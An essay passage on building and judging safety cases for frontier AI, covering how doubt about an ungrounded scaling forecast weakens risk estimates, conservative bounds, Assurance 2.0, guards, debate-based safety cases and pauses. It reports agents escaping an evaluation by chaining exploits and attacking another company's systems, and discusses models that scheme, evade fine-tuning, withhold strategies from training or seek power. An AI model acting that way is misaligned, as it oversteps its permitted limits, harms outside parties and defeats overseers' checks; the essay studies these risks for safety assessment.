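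Researchers at OpenAI then traced much of the effect to patterns inside the network associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. They found this explanation much faster than engineers came to understand metal fatigue, which took decades, and it gives developers a partial mechanism to test for. But it came only after the effect had surprised people. A developer who had written "this fine-tuning affects only coding" in a safety case in 2024 would have had no evidence against the claim, and many experts would probably have accepted it.

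Developers also assume that their test environments are isolated. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which agents escaped from an evaluation by chaining several exploits and compromised another company's live systems. Even if B's board approved only training in a sealed environment, it would need evidence that the environment can contain B.

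## How much does an ungrounded step weaken a safety case?

B's board has good reason to doubt claim 2c, that the power law still holds at ten times A's compute. Before deciding on the training run, the board needs to know how much this doubt should lower its confidence in the safety case as a whole. Suppose the developer concludes that the risk of B ever causing the harm is one in a million.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

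Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like this is conditional. It is the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The board also has to count the cases in which the argument is flawed:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that the argument is". Suppose the board thinks there is a 5% chance that claim 2c is false, and that B would then have a 1% chance of causing the harm. With these invented numbers,

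P(harm) = 10^(−6) × 0.95 + 10^(−2) × 0.05 ≈ 5 × 10^(−4)

The risk is about one in 2,000, which is about 500 times the developer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the curve is wrong. Halving the probability of that error would roughly halve the risk, but if the developer ran more tests and cut its own estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the risk would still be about one in 2,000.

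B's inability argument implies zero risk if it is sound, but the total risk is again about 5 × 10^(−4). The correction matters much less for a modest claim. It would raise a claimed risk of one in a thousand only to about 1.5 in a thousand.

Ord and colleagues accept that flawed arguments in general can err in either direction, so B might be safer than the developer thinks. But when the claimed risk is already close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

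Critics have also objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. B's developer can't use this reply, because its own red team has described how a capable enough model would cause the harm.

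Their argument might itself be mistaken. They consider a report that claims a risk of 10^(−9), which they would revise to 10^(−6), and suppose a 90% chance that the revision is wrong. The remaining 10% chance that it is right still raises the estimate to about 10^(−7), a hundred times the report's figure.

### Where would the 5% come from?

Ord and colleagues don't expect anyone to find accurate values for the chance of a flaw, but they give rough lower limits. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about one paper in 16,000. One analysis estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than retractions, because someone has to notice a flaw before a journal retracts the paper. Arithmetic is another source of error. Hospital staff make dosing mistakes in roughly 1–2% of cases,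 even though patients' lives may depend on the sums.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One influential analysis used around 30 steps to put the risk below 2 × 10^(−9) per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a mistake somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

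The collider's safety case had a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below 10^(−12) per year, so the original conclusion was apparently right even though part of the support for it was flawed.

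Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model derived from the theory, and calculations with the model, to find where it might fail. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, the model was wrong. The bomb's designers understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of one isotope, lithium-7. The yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4–8 they had predicted, and the fallout killed a fisherman.

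In B's case, a second engineer can check the calculations in an afternoon. But the model is a power law with no theory to derive it from, so reviewers have to judge it almost entirely by how well it fits the data. An astronomer predicting an asteroid's path can use the theory of gravity to work out which simplifications are harmless, such as ignoring what the asteroid is made of. B's reviewers can't do this for the power law's simplifications, such as treating compute as the only thing that matters. Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of tasks scaled predictably, so 5% seems a low estimate of the chance of error, even allowing for B's clean scores.

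The missing theory also makes it harder to estimate the other unknown, the risk if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues call this the most difficult part of the formula to estimate. Engineers often know how a well-understood rule will fail and by how much, but if the power law fails, B might succeed on 25% of the proxy tasks or on 80%. The developer can't use the inability argument to estimate this risk, because the figure applies only when that argument has failed. The assumed 1% would have to come from something else, such as evidence about safeguards.

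### If the board knows nothing about the remaining doubt

A cautious board that can't defend the 1% could assume that B is certain to cause the harm if claim 2c is false. The total risk is then just over 5%.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, derive this kind of bound for software. They work with the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a system fails on one randomly chosen use. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that this probability is below 10^(−4), but can't say anything about the other 1%. In the worst case that fits this opinion, there is a 99% chance that the probability is exactly 10^(−4) and a 1% chance that the system fails every time:

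0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

So if we are 99% confident that a system fails at most once per 10,000 uses, we can guarantee only that it fails at most about once per hundred. In general, if the claimed limit is *y* and the doubt about it is *x*, the guaranteed limit is *x* + *y* − *xy*. This is never smaller than *x*, however small *y* is.

British regulators faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s, when they licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The designers wanted the software that shuts the reactor down to fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Experts disagreed about whether the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided backup, and the regulators accepted that figure.

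According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the reasoning at the time seemed to be that people who were fairly confident in one in 10,000 could safely treat one in 1,000 as true. Under the bound, an expert would need 99.91% confidence in the claim of one in 10,000 before the claim of one in 1,000 followed. Later tests supported the figure of one in 1,000 with high confidence.

The bound improves quickly once the system is in use. If an expert is 99% confident in a limit of 0.05%, the bound starts at 1.05%. It falls to 0.30% after one success, which rules out a system that always fails, and to 0.057% after 50. It never drops below 0.05%, because the expert has expressed no confidence in anything better. These figures also assume that the trial uses are typical of later ones and that observers recognise every failure. B has no uses to count, so the board has only the starting figure.

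### How aviation turns confidence in a design into confidence in a fleet

The guaranteed limit can fall below 0.05% if the expert also believes that the system may have no faults. Bishop and colleagues calculate that if 90 of the expert's 99 percentage points of confidence are that the system is faultless, 50 successes bring the limit down to about 0.012%. Rushby uses the same idea to explain why aircraft certification works, even though no test could demonstrate a failure rate of 10^(−9) per hour.

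His explanation starts from what regulators fundamentally ask for, which is that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. Let *p* be the confidence that a system has no fault that could cause such a failure, and *q* the chance that a faulty system fails on any one flight. A system without faults survives every flight. A faulty one survives *n* independent flights with probability (1 − q)^n. The overall chance of surviving them all is therefore

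p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.001, this is 94% for a thousand flights and 90% for a hundred thousand, and it never falls below 90% however many flights there are. Good reasons to believe that a design has no dangerous faults therefore support a claim about the distant future that no feasible amount of testing could support.

Still, if regulators certify ten types of aircraft with 90% confidence in each, they should expect one of them to have a dangerous fault. They need some assurance that even this one won't fail soon, so they look at flights already completed without failure. But nobody knows *q*, the chance that a faulty system fails on a given flight. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) gets round this by calculating the worst value *q* could have. If *q* were large, a faulty system would probably have failed already, and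 if it were tiny, the system would probably survive the next period too, so the most dangerous value lies in between.

Their formula gives the following guarantees for a system that has completed some period without failure and is about to start another of the same length:

| Initial confidence that the system has no faults | Guaranteed chance of surviving the next period |
|---|---|
| 90% | 97% |
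| 50% | 83% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0% | 0% |

With no confidence in the design, a clean record guarantees nothing. Littlewood and Strigini calculated an even chance of surviving another period of the same length by making a particular assumption about which failure rates were plausible beforehand, whereas these guarantees hold for any such assumption.

The guarantee weakens as the prediction reaches further ahead, so test flights can't give regulators confidence in a whole service life. A new aircraft type may have made about a thousand test flights, while the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights when Rushby wrote. He argues that regulators initially need confidence only in roughly the first six months of service, when there are few aircraft. If those months pass without failure, the longer record supports a prediction for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

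For example, with 90% initial confidence, a thousand flights without failure guarantee at least a 93% chance of surviving the next 9,000. Those 10,000 flights then give the same guarantee for the next 90,000. Five such stages would bring the total to a hundred million flights.

If a fault does show up, investigators look for the cause and regulators can order repairs or ground the fleet, as they did with the Boeing 787 over its batteries in 2013. Rushby cites a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves safety in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying and some repairs are imperfect. This relies on another rule of aircraft design, that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, which means most faults show up in minor incidents. Developers of frontier AI can't count on this for the gravest harms.

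Nobody designed certification around this mathematics, which explains only in retrospect why certification has succeeded. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) proposed testing the theory experimentally. One obstacle is that the best software should show no faults after development and no failures in service, so researchers can't judge a standard by counting the faults or failures it prevents. In lecture slides from 2018, he still listed finding a credible way to estimate *p* as a research problem, even for ordinary software.

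### What would it mean for a neural network to have no faults?

Strigini and Povyakalo describe two kinds of evidence for *p*. One is a company's record of using the same process to make a series of similar products that all turned out to be faultless. The other is rough knowledge of how many faults its programmers leave in a product and what share of them its checks catch. In both cases, a product that has run for years without trouble could still contain a fault, so Strigini and Povyakalo allow for products whose failure rate is zero or very close to it. But nobody can be certain that the new product resembles the old ones. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, study how much operating experience with earlier, similar systems can support, and they also have to assume this similarity.

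People find it easiest to believe that a system is faultless when it is simple. Bishop and colleagues imagine an expert who says that a program does very little, has a simple design, and has passed some formal verification, so the engineers may have got it completely right. An expert who thinks a system is too complex to be correct has to argue instead that its failure rate is very small, which is much harder.

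A large language model is one of the complex systems. If it must never give a harmful answer, its developers usually know that it has faults, because testers keep finding prompts that produce such answers. For that requirement, *p* is practically zero, so the bottom row of the table applies.

An inability argument is more promising because it concerns one kind of harm. A model that lacks the necessary capability can't cause that harm on any use, so it counts as faultless for this purpose. The confidence *p* is then confidence in the inability argument. For B, *p* depends on claim 2c, so the ungrounded step limits the one number that would let the developer's claim extend beyond the available tests. If the board could justify 95% confidence in the argument, a clean record would support strong predictions, but the board has only five scores and a log of three comparable forecasts on which to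 base that figure.

Even with a good value for *p*, the developer would struggle to build confidence in stages. The formula assumes that uses are independent and occur under the same conditions, but conditions change as attackers adapt and developers keep adding tools. Each successor to B would also need its own value of *p*.

Self-driving cars show how much more testing is needed when the rest of the safety case is weak. Rushby estimates that 100,000 km of failure-free driving, with no other evidence, gives only modest confidence in the next 100,000 km. With a good assurance case, 20,000 km would be enough for strong confidence. But when a car relies on deep learning, he finds it hard to get evidence beyond "collecting miles".

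### What a second argument adds

A developer can also reduce the doubt by adding a different argument for the same conclusion. Ord and colleagues praise physicists' analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole. The physicists argued that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that did no damage. If they could shed it, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the Earth, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The conclusion is false only if all three arguments fail, and they depend on fairly different parts of physics.

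If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1% only if their errors are independent. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) warns against assuming this. It analyses a safety case that combines operational testing with a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. The tests need an "oracle", a way of deciding whether each output is correct. If engineers have misunderstood what the system should do, they are likely to write both a wrong specification and a wrong oracle, and the program will pass its proof and its tests while doing the wrong thing.

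In one plausible example, adding the proof cut the doubt to a third of its level with testing alone, a worthwhile gain but much smaller than multiplying the two doubts would give. Littlewood and Wright also found that a second argument can lower overall confidence even when all its results are favourable. This might happen if programs are easier to prove correct when the specification is too simple. A successful proof would then be a reason to suspect that both the specification and the oracle had left out a hazard. They take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs that would produce this effect.

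Suppose B's developer adds a second curve, fitted to experiments on how much each model helps people without technical training, and it also predicts that B will be harmless. Each curve has a 5% chance of failing for reasons of its own, such as badly chosen tasks. Both also depend on trends below A's scale continuing up to B's, and there is a 5% chance that they don't.

Either curve alone leaves a doubt of about 10%. If the curves failed independently, using both would reduce the doubt to about 1%. Because they share an assumption, using both reduces it only to 5.2%, and adding more curves that share the assumption could not bring it below 5%.

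The developer would do better to add an argument that doesn't rely on extrapolation, for example that B will run in a sealed environment. But this argument still isn't independent of the curve, because if the power law underestimates B's capabilities, B is also more likely to escape. Suppose the environment has a 2% chance of failing if the forecast is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. With a 5% chance that the forecast is wrong, the environment's average chance of failing is 3.4%. Multiplying 3.4% by 5%, as if the two failures were independent, gives a 0.17% chance that both protections fail. The correct figure is 30% of 5%, or 1.5%, which is about nine times higher.

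### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubt

In Assurance 2.0, the method that the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used, assessors calculate how confident they should be in the top claim as the last step. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to Goemans and colleagues' safety case template for cyberattacks. Assessors first check that the argument is logically valid and that the evidence for each claim is strong enough. They then look for defeaters, ideally with help from outsiders whose job is to find flaws. If they can't settle a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. They may accept minor remaining doubts, but only after assessing the risk.

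Barrett and colleagues based the calculation on part of the template's branch on novel attacks. This part claims that the developer would need at most seven days to detect such an attack and take the model offline. For illustration, they assumed 60% confidence that monitoring would detect the attack within a day, 90% that staff would revise the safety case within five more days, and 80% that they could then take the model offline within a day. They also assigned a confidence to each of the four warrants connecting these claims and their evidence to the conclusion.

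Multiplying the figures, as if the claims were independent, gave 20% confidence in the seven-day limit. Another method is to add up the doubts, which is safe however they are related, because the doubt about a conclusion can't exceed the total doubt about everything that supports it. Here the doubts added up to more than 100%, so the guaranteed confidence was zero. The two methods nearly agree when every doubt is small, so under either one, each part needs 99.3% confidence to reach 95% overall.

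Barrett and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in calculating confidence. If a developer adds a relevant claim that it had left unstated, the calculated confidence goes down, so a thorough safety case can score lower than a careless one. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, but such adjustments are subjective. The three claims about the seven-day limit may also depend on the same staff and budget. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend calculating confidence mainly for less critical systems.

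Credible starting figures are also hard to find. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters in the template was to hold up. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The eighth, for the defeater that a model might scheme and evade fine-tuning, was 19%. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, so the procedure is reproducible, but the estimates could still be wrong.

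For B, the assessors might never reach the calculation. The doubt about whether the curve bends is a defeater of claim 2c. The developer has neither refuted nor confirmed it, and it is too serious to accept as minor. Under Assurance 2.0, this leaves claim 2c, claim 2 and the top claim unsupported. That is a clearer answer than one in 2,000, provided that the developer reports the defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often poorly, which makes it hard for an auditor to tell whether a doubt was resolved or dropped.

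### Should anyone trust the numbers?

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve methods of calculating confidence, not including Assurance 2.0. They found that the methods' inventors had rarely tested them through experiments or historical studies. Most inventors presented one example in which the answer looked reasonable. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then varied it, usually keeping the same structure and kinds of input, to see whether the method could give an implausible answer. Nine of the twelve did.

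One such case shows only that a method sometimes fails, and engineers use many imperfect methods. Graydon and Holloway accept that a method might still do better on average than the alternatives, but they say its supporters have to show this. Until someone does, they don't think a calculated confidence should help decide whether a critical system goes into service. They also worry that managers will trust a figure because it looks rigorous.

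Five years later, Nešić (2021) still presents the argument for calculating how much to believe a safety case. Assessors already read a safety case and decide whether they believe it enough to accept it. Comparing a calculated degree of belief with a preset threshold is meant to mirror that process. This explains why people want such a method, but it doesn't supply the evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

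A better reply comes from Sizewell B. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody could say afterwards how confident the assessors had been in the figure of one in 1,000, how confident they needed to be, or how far their confidence in one in 10,000 had fallen short. Without numbers, two experts can both report "high confidence" when one means 90% and the other 99.9%. Under the conservative bound, 90% confidence allows a hundred times as much failure as 99.9%. Rushby suggests, as a compromise, that assessors try out different numbers to sharpen their judgement and then make the decision informally.

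The criticism also applies less to the formulas for flawed arguments and conservative bounds than to the methods in NASA's review, because the formulas follow directly from the rules of probability and only their inputs are in dispute. Nobody can certify that a risk is low using bad inputs, but those inputs can still be enough to reject a claim.

B's developer put the chance of harm at one in a million. If B has a 1% chance of causing the harm when the curve is wrong, that figure requires the chance that the curve is wrong to be below one in 10,000. If safeguards cut the 1% to 0.1%, the limit rises to one in 1,000. To show from a record of similar forecasts that the chance is below even this higher limit, the developer would need about 3,000 correct forecasts in a row, and it has only three. The board can therefore reject the one-in-a-million figure without settling whether the chance that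 the curve is wrong is 5% or 50%.

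## What can developers and regulators do while the theory is missing?

If B's board rejects the claim of a one-in-a-million risk, it still has to decide what the developer may do next. A tested theory of how success on the proxy tasks depends on compute may be years away. Until then, the board has five main options. Each reduces reliance on claim 2c, that the power law still holds at ten times A's compute.

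| Response | What it replaces | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claim less | A general claim of safety, with one about a short period and a fixed setting | Everything outside that period and setting |
| Publish forecasts before training | A curve chosen to fit old scores, with one that has a public record | Failures that nobody thought to forecast |
| Add a simple safeguard that engineers can verify | Trust in the model, with trust in the safeguard | Harms that no simple safeguard can recognise |
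| Design the system to come with a guarantee | The forecast, with a proof | Whether the proof's assumptions are true |
| Delay | The need for a forecast now | What evidence should end the delay |

### Claiming less

Barrett and colleagues' 2026 trial shows how much a claim may have to be narrowed. The chief executive of RobotCorp, a fictional robot manufacturer, first wanted to use Gemini 2.5 throughout the company. The analysts found objections to DeepMind's published safety case that they couldn't answer, so they limited the proposal to a coding agent for the product team and added controls on its code. They still had no evidence that the controls would work, and eventually changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls.

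Their draft safety case claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm through its use over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The claim covers a particular model version, the software around it and a set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until engineers have tested it again.

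A three-month limit restricts how long the agent writes code, but robots may run that code for years, so the analysts counted harm over the products' whole lifetime. They also left misuse and honest mistakes to separate safety cases, which the project did not write. Someone has to check that the narrow claims together cover all the risks, because each claim could be well supported while a serious danger lies outside all of them.

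The analysts divided the 1 in 10,000 target equally between harm with and without human malice, then halved the share without malice, which left 1 in 40,000 for scheming. They noted that the original target had no derivation, so the smaller figures don't have one either. Aviation's figure of one in a billion per flight hour also includes an arbitrary step, but it starts from accident records. Deriving a target for RobotCorp would require considering how many companies might make the same claim. If a thousand companies renewed the claim every three months and each only just met the 1 in 10,000 target, we should expect unacceptable harm about once every two and a half years.

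The trial also exposed a hidden condition in DeepMind's case. Barrett and colleagues point out that the case assumed Google's own oversight, so it relied partly on controls that customers don't receive with the model. They recommend that developers publish the conditions under which a safety result applies, as makers of railway and car components do, along with the known ways the model can fail.

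### Simplifications that are true enough

The trial was mainly meant to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand what they are approving. Barrett and colleagues worry that people now produce safety documents under time pressure and with AI assistance, so a coherent document no longer shows that anyone understands the system.

The method draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that understanding often depends on "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that aren't literally true but are true enough for their purpose. For example, engineers treat air as a continuous fluid when they calculate the lift on a wing, although air consists of separate molecules.

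The method requires two documents. The first extends the safety case with checks on whether its parts fit together, whether evidence supports them, whether its simplifications are true enough, and whether it agrees with what people know in related fields. In the second, the decision-maker claims to understand enough to make the decision. They must support this claim by explaining the argument, challenging it, and predicting how it would change in new conditions. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

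The team examined four simplifications from DeepMind's case, such as treating an AI's stealth as equivalent to a human's. None qualified as a felicitous falsehood. Three lacked enough evidence, and the team had already replaced the part of the argument that used the fourth. The team also compared its own case with British guidance on human insiders and found that it had overlooked the possibility that an agent might influence employees or help a malicious one.

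These checks found real gaps, but the trial provides little evidence that the method improves decisions. Four people, supported by two others, spent 12 weeks on an invented company. They designed tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody took the tests.

The power law in B's case may be a felicitous falsehood. Nobody believes it literally, because it eventually predicts success rates above 100%, but it might be true enough at ten times A's compute. The method lets board members defer to an expert on points they can't follow, if they have good grounds to trust that expert. They can defer on the code that fits the curve, but not on claim 2c, because no expert understands why the curve should continue. Barrett and colleagues treat a gap like this as a reason not to decide if the decision depends on it and nobody can close it.

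### Forecasts that can fail in public

The developer could test whether the power law is accurate enough by publishing forecasts before training and recording every miss. At five times A's compute, the power law predicts 19% and the rival two-source formula predicts 25%. The developer could publish a range of 17–22% and agree to stop if the result falls outside it. If the rival formula were correct, the result on 1,000 tasks would fall outside that range about 99% of the time.

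Publishing forecasts in advance stops a developer from choosing a curve after seeing the results or leaving out the forecasts that failed. Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished trials, and in 2005 leading journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance.

A developer that makes four such forecasts a year would need almost 15 years to record the 59 successes in a row that would show 95% reliability. Twenty such developers could collect 59 forecasts in about nine months if they reported to a shared register, which a regulator could run. But developers who use similar methods might all be wrong at once, so the pooled record would be weaker evidence than 59 independent forecasts.

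Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes a more demanding kind of test in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He worked for several years as a physicist alongside engineers who built missile guidance systems and instruments for a solar probe. Their tests produced large amounts of data rather than just a pass or fail result. The engineers compared the data with a detailed model of how the component worked, and a mismatch could reveal something the model had left out. B's developer has no such model, but it could forecast success on each kind of task separately. This would make a rare but fast-growing skill easier to notice than it would be in an average.

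Forecasts still cover only what someone has thought to measure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. It concludes that this experience supports iterative deployment, which means releasing a system in stages and learning from each one.

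This is a good argument for using a model in a small setting before a large one, because nobody can extrapolate the results of a test that doesn't exist yet. But it holds only if the early failures are small enough to learn from. In the month OpenAI published this defence, its agents' attack on Hugging Face showed that even an evaluation can harm people outside the company.

Byrnes objects to relying on gradual progress at all. He writes that if you feared a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere, it wouldn't help to test one with a tenth of the yield first, and then one with a fifth. The analogy understates how much testing can show about B's proxy tasks, where success rises gradually and a test at half scale is informative. It fits better when the question is what an AI would do if it had a real opportunity to seize power, since no safe test can provide that opportunity.

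### Trusting something simpler than the model

A developer can limit a complicated model with a simple device whose behaviour engineers understand, instead of predicting what the model will do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, call such a device a guard. Their example is automatic emergency braking, which the United States will require on new cars by September 2029. A simple sensor such as radar detects an obstacle, and a rule based on the physics of the vehicle decides when to brake. Engineers can be very confident in such a guard for a limited situation, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph, even if a neural network is driving.

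Simple guards are also crude. The emergency brake might stop a car violently for a cardboard box and cause a rear-end collision. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a separate system that uses machine learning to spot possible hazards earlier and, for example, change lanes. Nobody can fully assure this system either, but the safety case relies on it only to reduce how often the brake has to act.

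RobotCorp's analysts planned physical limits on the robots that the agent's code could not override. These could work because a robot injures people mainly by moving, and a simple device can measure and stop movement. The analysts also wanted to stop the agent from changing the tools that check its code. If it had helped write several of those tools, they might all miss the same faults.

B's developer would struggle to specify such a guard for use by the public. If B could give someone instructions for a weapon, the guard would have to recognise them in any wording, even if the person spread the questions over many conversations. No simple measurement separates dangerous instructions from ordinary chemistry. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers of general-purpose models can guard only weakly against broad problems such as illegality, because they don't know how the models will be used.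 Guards are more promising when a separate program can check the output, as it can for some computer code. Bloomfield and Rushby also claim that language models have no model of the world, which many researchers dispute, but the difficulty with unknown uses doesn't depend on that claim.

A guard is easier to specify during training. A model trained on computers with no outside connection can't attack another company over the internet, whatever it has learned. But people eventually have to take the results out, and those could be misleading or dangerous.

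### Systems designed to come with a guarantee

Some researchers hope to replace forecasts with proofs. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a programme called Guaranteed Safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification. The proof might establish only that the chance of a violation is below some limit.

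The verifier could be a small program that engineers trust, but its proof applies only to the modelled world. If the world model leaves out a hazard, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is flawless. Proving anything about a large network is also very hard. Bloomfield and Rushby note that formal methods can verify small neural networks but not ones of the relevant size and complexity. Feakins and colleagues likewise expect these methods to be hard to apply to general-purpose networks, given long-standing doubts about their practicality even for modest software.

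Supporters can reply that the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network, because it can check each action the network proposes. This reply is strong where engineers can write down both the world model and the specification, as they might for an industrial controller. But a verifier used this way is a sophisticated guard, and it has the same difficulty with B, because its world model would have to predict what people will do with B's answers.

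The safety case outlined in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) would rest on the claim that training has made a model honest enough not to cause harm, even if it is capable of harm. During training, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, and a human, or a model that imitates human judges, rewards the winner. This is meant to make honesty the best strategy, because each system has an incentive to expose the other's errors.

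The sketch concerns an agent that does AI research inside a company, and it relies on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

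Buhl and colleagues describe this as the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. That theory is incomplete. Theorists have proved that debaters with unlimited computing power could settle extremely hard questions before a much weaker judge, but real debaters have limited computing power. In experiments, debate has made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but so far not when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

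Several assumptions need evidence that nobody has yet. A model might avoid trying certain winning strategies so that training doesn't reinforce them, and Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. A dishonest debater might win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. Buhl and colleagues think a new form of debate can prevent this, provided that small errors in the debaters' probability estimates don't change the final answer, but they left the evidence for this blank. Human judges must also be free of serious systematic bias. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can currently make a strong safety argument from the sketch.

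The fourth claim limits what even a completed version could cover, because it requires the damage from one bad decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next round of training, to stay small. If each decision could cost at most $1,000 and the company retrained the system after every thousand decisions, it could lose at most $1 million between rounds. Such a limit is plausible for the proposed agent, which works in an offline data centre that staff regularly reset, but not for B if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

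### How much should a regulator ask for?

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, want developers to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A developer should remove a hazard if it can, reduce it if it can't, and record who accepts the remaining risk. In their example of weapons knowledge, the developer first removes what relevant material it can from the training data. Because some will remain, it then trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds further safeguards. B's developer could also remove relevant material before training. This would reduce its reliance on the forecast, but it would also make B less like the five models the curve is based on.

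British regulation allows a company to stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this rule helps with risks such as human extinction, where even a tiny chance might otherwise seem to rule out any deployment. They note that frontier AI has no established industry standards from which to derive detailed safety requirements. Their approach would give a reviewer a much better record of the developer's choices, but it would not explain why the power law should hold.

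Byrnes agrees with the engineering ideal but doubts that anyone knows how to apply it to very capable AI. Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, had urged researchers to write specifications hundreds of pages long, with acceptable error tolerances. Byrnes replies that engineers can specify what a bridge should do, but an AI that founds and runs a company is valuable because it does things nobody could have specified.

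Byrnes argues that a list of prohibitions doesn't solve the problem, because a clever system that follows the letter of the rules will find loopholes. If it reliably follows their spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of rules. He says nobody knows how to guarantee that a system will follow either the letter or the spirit. One commenter suggested aiming for high reliability on narrow tasks instead. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail in cold rain. He regards deep understanding as the minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and admits he doesn't know how to get it.

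Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is sceptical of safety cases. He thinks they have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, because people in their own field have long worried about "paper safety", in which a safety case is used merely to approve a decision already made.

Companies are also unlikely to produce very strong safety cases for the most capable systems soon. Suppose that, after testing, a developer still sees a 5% chance that its model is scheming, and a regulator will accept only a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from this cause. The developer then has to show that its safeguards would work at least nine times in ten against a model trying to defeat them. It would also have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments. A company that stopped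 for years to gather this evidence would fall behind its competitors, and if it considers itself more careful than they are, it may conclude that stopping would make everyone less safe.

If only one company is required to make a safety case, it has a strong incentive to write a weak one and call it sufficient. A frank estimate that the risk is 5% would be more useful to the public. But an unsuccessful safety case would also be valuable if a regulator had the power to stop every developer without a better one.

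### Waiting

Delay has become a real option. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

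A pause alone doesn't support claim 2c, so its value depends on what the developer does in the meantime. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which makes a model easier to contain but not easier to predict. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reports her view, adds that there is no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic will take enough time.

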